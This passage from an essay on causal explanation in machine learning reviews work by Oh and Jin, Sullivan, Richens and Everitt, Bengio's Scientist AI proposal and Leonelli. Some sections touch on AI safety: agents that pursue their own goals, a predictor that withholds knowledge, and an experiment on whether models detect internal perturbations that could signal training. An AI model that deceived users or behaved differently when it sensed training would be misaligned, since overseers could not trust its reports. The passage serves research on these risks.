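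The second example is harder. Suppose that in every hospital available for testing, staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on position will make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, however many patients the researchers add. A single sick patient in the position used for healthy ones would distinguish the two models, but someone would have to suspect that position matters and then arrange that case deliberately.

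Finally, Oh and Jin consider a model that is right about every possible input and uses no shortcuts. It may still reach its answers by different steps from those in nature, just as two programs can make the same storm forecasts even if only one of them has a step for air pressure.

An obvious reply is to build the right structure into the model, as Lemos and colleagues did. Oh and Jin answer that this structure is a claim about the world and needs support from somewhere else. That is true of the orbit network, where Newton's second and third laws came from physics textbooks. But the result is still informative, because even with those laws in place, the data were needed to pick out an inverse square from countless other formulas. Oh and Jin's argument rules out relying on reliability and faithfulness alone, but not combining them with assumptions that have good independent support.

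### Explanations as hypotheses

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) takes a more favourable view of opaque models. A model can show how something could happen before anyone knows whether it does happen that way. The main limit on our understanding is then "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the world, rather than the model's complexity.

Sullivan's main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin on a board stand for people of two races. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, so a coin with eight neighbours stays if at least three are like itself. Even though coins stay put when they are moderately outnumbered, the board ends up segregated. This suggested that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city, but gave no evidence that they had done so anywhere. Two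 decades later, William Clark tested the idea with data on real people and found limited support for the claim that individual preferences are one cause of actual segregation.

Schelling's model is simple enough to run by hand, so it shows how people can test a hypothesis from a model but not how to get one from a neural network. Sullivan also discusses Deep Patient, a network that learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicted 78 diseases. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors screen so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that having had a test does little to predict who will develop it. If so, the network was partly predicting disease from doctors' decisions to order tests, much as the first sepsis model used their orders for antibiotics. Researchers could investigate that idea with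 further studies.

Sullivan argues that researchers don't need to know more about how a network works to understand the disease. This seems right once they have a hypothesis and need evidence for it. But to form the hypothesis, they have to know which patterns the network relies on, and if they were given a false explanation, they would test the wrong ones.

### What success across many changes implies

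The X-ray examples suggest that a model's performance after something changes is better evidence of what it has learned than its performance on familiar cases. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a strong version of this. If an agent makes the best possible decision after each of a large set of changes to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes of whatever it is trying to achieve, along with their probabilities. If its decisions are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

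The theorem has several conditions:

- The changes include setting any variable to any value, altering its values by a fixed rule, and choosing at random between such changes. They apply to hidden variables too.
- The agent knows which change, or which random mixture of changes, it faces, but can't retrain.
- No single decision is best in every environment.
- The decision doesn't affect the environment. Forecasting the weather meets this condition, but choosing a treatment doesn't.
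- The variables include all common causes, and each has a finite number of possible values.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely tuned ones in which a cause never affects the average result.

Whoever does the reconstruction must also know what the agent is trying to achieve.

The original barometer example shows why success under ordinary conditions isn't enough. Two agents decide each day whether to cover a garden. An agent loses 1 point for covering it and 2 points if a storm hits while it's uncovered, so it's worth covering when the chance of a storm is above 50%. The first agent's model treats the barometer's needle as a cause of storms. The second agent's model treats low pressure as the cause of both storms and the needle's fall. On ordinary days, both agents cover the garden when the needle falls, because the chance of a storm is then 72.5%, and leave it uncovered otherwise,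 so no number of ordinary days will distinguish them.

Then the owner pushes the needle down. The first agent covers the garden, but the second doesn't, because the chance of a storm is only 0.20. To do well on both kinds of day, an agent needs the causal knowledge of whether the needle fell on its own or somebody pushed it.

The proof also recovers the 0.20. Imagine a machine that can make a storm. With probability q the owner pushes the needle, and otherwise the machine makes a storm. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If p is the chance of a storm after a push, the overall chance is:

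q × p + (1 − q)

This falls below 0.5 when q is greater than 0.5 / (1 − p). An experimenter can vary q and find the value at which the agent stops covering the garden. If that value is 0.625, then p must be 0.20. Repeating the procedure for air pressure would give 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.05 otherwise, which shows that pressure does affect storms.

The orbit transformer predicted orbits accurately in new solar systems, but these came from the same simulation as its training data, and nothing disturbed their planets. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that the transformer learned the law of gravity. Richens and Everitt contrast this kind of success with what we expect of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases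 cause symptoms.

The fourth condition excludes the decision the pneumonia model was meant to support, because treating patients at home changes their chance of dying. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue goals through their actions, but an agent that looks only one step ahead can act perfectly without learning how its actions change the world.

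The theorem doesn't contradict Oh and Jin. It concerns the information in an agent's decisions, and the agent's internal steps may look nothing like a causal diagram. Someone also has to know that the agent succeeds after all these changes, which requires evidence from outside the model, either from making the changes or from a trusted simulation of them.

Extracting the causal knowledge could also take a lot of work. Richens and Everitt demonstrated it in simulated environments with two hidden variables. With n yes/no variables, an exhaustive version of their procedure has to find n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ probabilities, each by looking for a switching point like the 0.625 above. That is 4 probabilities for two variables, 5,120 for ten, and about 1.6 quadrillion for 46, the number of facts about each patient in the pneumonia records. The number would be smaller if someone already knew which variables can't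 affect one another.

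## Scientist AI: a proposal for predictors that state causal hypotheses

Richens and Everitt's method of reconstructing causes from an agent's decisions takes an enormous number of measurements. It would be easier if the system wrote down its causal theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their main motive is safety. They worry about AI agents that pursue their own goals, so they want a system that only explains and predicts. But the design would also help in the earlier cases, where people had accurate models but no causal explanation.

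The system has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data. Each theory is a set of statements about what causes what, in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories.

### Averaging over theories

Each theory gets a weight proportional to:

2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The first factor halves the weight for every extra bit it takes to write the theory down, and the second rewards theories that fit the data. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the system answers a question with:

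P(answer | question) = Σ weight × P(answer | question, theory)

For example, suppose two theories fit the pneumonia records equally well. The first is that asthma itself protects patients. The second, which takes three more bits to write down, is that intensive care protects them. The risks below are the made-up ones from the pneumonia section, where patients with asthma have a 5% risk of death in hospital and a 20% risk at home.

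| Theory | Weight | Predicted risk of death at home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma protects patients | 8/9 | 5% |
| Intensive care protects patients | 1/9 | 20% |
| **Weighted average** | | **6.7%** |

Bengio and colleagues point out that when several explanations fit equally well, ordinary training often lets a network settle on one. Such a network might output 5% with complete confidence. Averaging over the explanations gives a more cautious estimate, but it is still below 7%, so a hospital that treats everyone under that threshold at home would send the patient home. The preference for short theories is harmful here because the better explanation has an extra step.

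The written theories are more useful than the average. A doctor who reads that the forecast depends on whether asthma or intensive care protects patients can judge which is more likely. A system that had also learned from medical texts would presumably give much more weight to the theory that intensive care protects them.

This works only if the system generates the second theory. Ten variables can form about 4.2 quintillion different causal diagrams, too many to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their weights. They compare this to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, since the network can miss a peak it has never visited. As a partial remedy, they would give it all existing scientific theories as candidates. If it still never generated the intensive-care theory, the system would answer 5%, and the average would not show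 that a theory was missing.

### Keeping the theories readable

Shorter theories get more weight, and Bengio and colleagues expect these to consist of many small mechanisms, each with only a few direct causes. Users could ask why the system believes any part of an explanation, then question that answer too. Each statement would have its own probability, given the statements before it. An argument with four steps, each 90% likely given the earlier ones, is 66% likely to be right throughout. If one step were only 60% likely, a reader could check it first.

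The system also has to separate what is true from what people write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning most training text into records of who claimed what, and when. For example, a record that the Flat Earth Society's website claims the Earth is accelerating upwards is true, even though the claim is false. For every such record, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible reason someone made it. A user could then ask what is true instead of what a person would probably write.

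Even so, the 2025 proposal does not guarantee a readable explanation for every answer. A causal theory can be short while the calculation from theory to answer is very long, and the inference machine would do that calculation with a neural network. The proposal gives the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large neural network. The most precise answers "will generally remain uninterpretable" unless the user keeps asking for more detailed explanations.

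Limited computing power can also affect which theory the system uses. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but solving them takes too much computation, so the system would favour approximations from chemistry. These work only in certain domains, and a user who reads such a theory still has to find out which ones.

### Two theories that fit the same records

More data won't always settle which theory is right. Suppose X is 1 half the time, and Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1 and 0.2 when X is 0. A typical 1,000 records would be:

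| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 400 | 100 |
| X = 0 | 100 | 400 |

The table is symmetrical. A theory in which Y causes X, with the same probabilities, fits it exactly as well as one in which X causes Y. The two theories are also equally long, so each gets half the weight, and a million more records won't change that. But they disagree about what happens if somebody forces X to be 1:

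X causes Y: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8
Y causes X: P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5
Average: 0.65

The weighted average, 0.65, is wrong under both theories. Such averages could be well calibrated across many questions like this one, but a person deciding whether to force X needs to know that the answer is either 0.8 or 0.5. More computing power doesn't help, because it brings the system's answers closer to the weighted average.

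A third theory is that something else causes both X and Y, as air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm. Forcing X would then leave Y at 0.5. How far this theory lowers the average depends on how much longer it is than the other two.

An experiment can distinguish between the first two theories. If somebody forces X to be 1 twenty times and Y is 1 in sixteen of them, the odds become 47 to 1 that X causes Y. If Y is 1 in only ten, they become 87 to 1 that Y causes X. Ruling out a common cause would require forcing Y as well. Scientist AI would suggest experiments for people to carry out, based on how much it expects each to reduce uncertainty about the theories. Choosing between two equally likely theories takes one bit of information. The first forced trial provides 0.07 bits on average, and another ordinary record provides none.

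Bengio and colleagues would use Scientist AI itself to reject dangerous or unethical experiments. One such experiment might be sending pneumonia patients home at random, which would settle the asthma question.

Timing can rule out some causal theories without an experiment. The 2026 design excludes theories in which a cause comes after its effect, so if X always happens before Y, Y can't cause X. But X and Y could still have a common cause, just as a drop in air pressure causes both the fall of a barometer's needle and the storm that follows.

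Another way is to assume that the same mechanisms operate in different places. Suppose that in a second town X is 1 in 68% of cases. If X causes Y and only the frequency of X has changed, Y will still be 1 in 80% of the cases where X is 1. If Y causes X and only the frequency of Y has changed, Y must now be 1 in 80% of all cases, because:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Y would then be 1 in 94% (0.64 / 0.68) of the cases where X is 1. Ordinary records from the second town could show whether the figure is 80% or 94%. But this works only if the mechanism is the same in both towns, which the records can't prove. Bengio and colleagues make a similar assumption in the 2026 design, which requires future events to follow mechanisms that operated in the past.

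Some of these ambiguities are harmless. In an example from the 2026 paper, the framework can't determine whether an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds or the reverse. The answer doesn't matter, because it's impossible to change one without changing the other.

### Theories that people can't understand

The true theory of some diseases or social problems may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Bengio and colleagues reply that science has explained a great deal with theories people can read, and that the system would search for more of these. If it found no short theory, it could use one that included the learned parameters of a specialised machine-learning model, and would replace it if it found a shorter one that fitted equally well.

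The work on planetary orbits gives this reply some support, because the formula Lemos and colleagues recovered was both shorter and more accurate than the network it came from. But they chose a problem Newton had already solved, and there may be no comparable formula for predicting sepsis or missed loan payments.

Splitting a theory into readable pieces helps only up to a point. Reading 10,000 mechanisms at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how they affect one another. But someone asking about a single patient might need to read only a few mechanisms.

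The 2026 paper also assumes that the system can express a correct theory. It defends this assumption by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, which covers every known scientific model. But a neural network with billions of learned numbers is also computer code, so a theory that the system can write down may still be one that nobody can understand.

### Whether the stated theory drives the prediction

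Language models often leave decisive facts out of their written reasons, and Scientist AI might do the same. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues add an Explainer, which generates statements relevant to a question. The main network estimates the probability that each statement is true and uses these probabilities to produce the final answer. Training penalises probabilities that contradict one another, so an argument that merely sounds good should lower the system's score.

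This ties the explanation to the answer more closely than a chain of thought does, but consistency alone isn't enough. If x is what the system knows about a case, z is a statement in the explanation and y is the predicted event, consistent probabilities always satisfy:

P(y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | z, x) + P(not z | x) × P(y | not z, x)

That is true whatever z is, even if it concerns an irrelevant coin toss, so the equation can't show that z matters. In the made-up example below, two loan applicants differ only in their postcode, and the explanation mentions only whether they have a steady income.

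| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a steady income | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of repaying with a steady income | 98% | 88% |
| Chance of repaying without one | 88% | 78% |
| Forecast | 93% | 83% |

Both forecasts are consistent, and both explanations cite income, yet the postcode accounts for the whole ten-point difference. An auditor could discover this by telling the system that both applicants have a steady income and seeing whether the forecasts still differ. Explicit statements allow this test, but somebody has to think of checking the postcode.

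A stricter design would let the facts of a case affect the answer only through the stated causes. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues seem to want this in *The Scientist AI*, where they write that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure". But this design could reduce accuracy. When Madsen and colleagues removed the part of a small language model that bypassed its concepts, the model's abilities declined too much.

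The 2026 design also lets the main network answer without the Explainer. The proposal acknowledges that the network might contain knowledge it can't put into words, and that the problem of getting at such knowledge is only partly solved. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes the aim as a system that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. A scientist could still use such a system to check a hypothesis, but it would be less useful to a refused borrower, because the withheld knowledge might be the reason for the refusal.

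### What LawZero has published

LawZero, Bengio's research organisation in Montreal, is developing Scientist AI. Its publications so far describe and analyse the design but do not report tests of a complete system. The July 2026 paper sets out what the conversion of training text must achieve, but it provides no finished algorithm for it and leaves testing to future work.

The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two quantities: how common, before training, such predictors are among those with similar error, and how much training can increase their share. In practice, nobody can directly calculate either quantity. The theorem also doesn't address whether the system's causal theories are correct.

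LawZero's researchers have also published an experiment on existing language models. They disturbed the internal values for one sentence in Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. The experiment may help show whether models can recognise that they are in training, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

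On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system. Fornasiere and colleagues say they are testing each component at increasing scales.

The best evidence that the world model could work comes from earlier, smaller systems. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which neural networks generated causal models from data, producing each one with a frequency roughly proportional to its weight. These systems covered narrow subjects with theories short enough for a small network to write. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still have to show the methods work at larger scales.

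### Smaller systems with explicit causes

If people can supply a causal theory, the system doesn't have to discover one. Leonelli (2026) proposes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a Bayesian network should do the reasoning while a language model handles the text. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities showing how each variable depends on those pointing to it.

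Leonelli's example is a claim for state benefits. Experts first draw the diagram, which includes the claimant's employment, income, residency and contributions. A language model reads the claim and suggests a value for each. The network checks whether the values fit together, sends them back to the language model for review if they don't, and calculates the result. Another language model then puts the result into words. A claimant who disagrees could challenge a particular value or arrow.

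The difficult step is turning text into values. If someone writes that they have been helping in their brother's shop, the system has to decide whether that counts as employment, and a mistake would affect the calculation even if the rest of it is readable. Leonelli says this step is unsolved and offers the benefits case as an illustration of how the parts would fit together. The case is also a favourable one because the law largely determines what makes someone eligible, whereas experts drawing the arrows for sepsis have no such authority to rely on.

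*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original predictor and adds a causal model to explain it. This is a post-hoc method, so the predictor doesn't have to represent any causes. The explanations use concepts that people understand, rather than pixels. The method was demonstrated on classifiers trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces.

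Suppose a classifier labels some faces as old. The causal model might include arrows from age to both grey hair and wrinkles, so changing only the hair leaves the wrinkles as they were, but changing the person's age alters both. The method works out the effects of such a change, converts the new description into a picture and runs the classifier on it. Bjøru and colleagues distinguish the label from the person's actual age, because the pixels cause the label but not the age.

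They measure a concept's importance by its probability of sufficiency. If X is the concept and Y is the label, this is:

P(Y would be 1 after do(X = 1) | X = 0 and Y = 0)

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the concept would have produced the label in a case that had neither. Even a correct causal diagram may not determine this number. In the earlier example, suppose experiments have shown that X causes Y, with Y at 0 in 80% of cases when X is 0 and at 1 in 80% of cases when X is 1. Changing X from 0 to 1 could then switch Y from 0 to 1 in 60% to 80% of all cases, depending on how much those two groups overlap. Dividing by the 80% that start with Y at 0 gives a probability of sufficiency between 75% and 100%.

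More experiments of the same kind can't narrow that range, because nobody can observe one case both with and without X at the same time. Bjøru and colleagues' method can therefore report a range when the causal model isn't fully specified. The uncertainty comes from the causal model of the concepts, for example about whether this person would have had wrinkles at an older age. It doesn't come from the classifier, which a researcher can run on both versions of a photograph.
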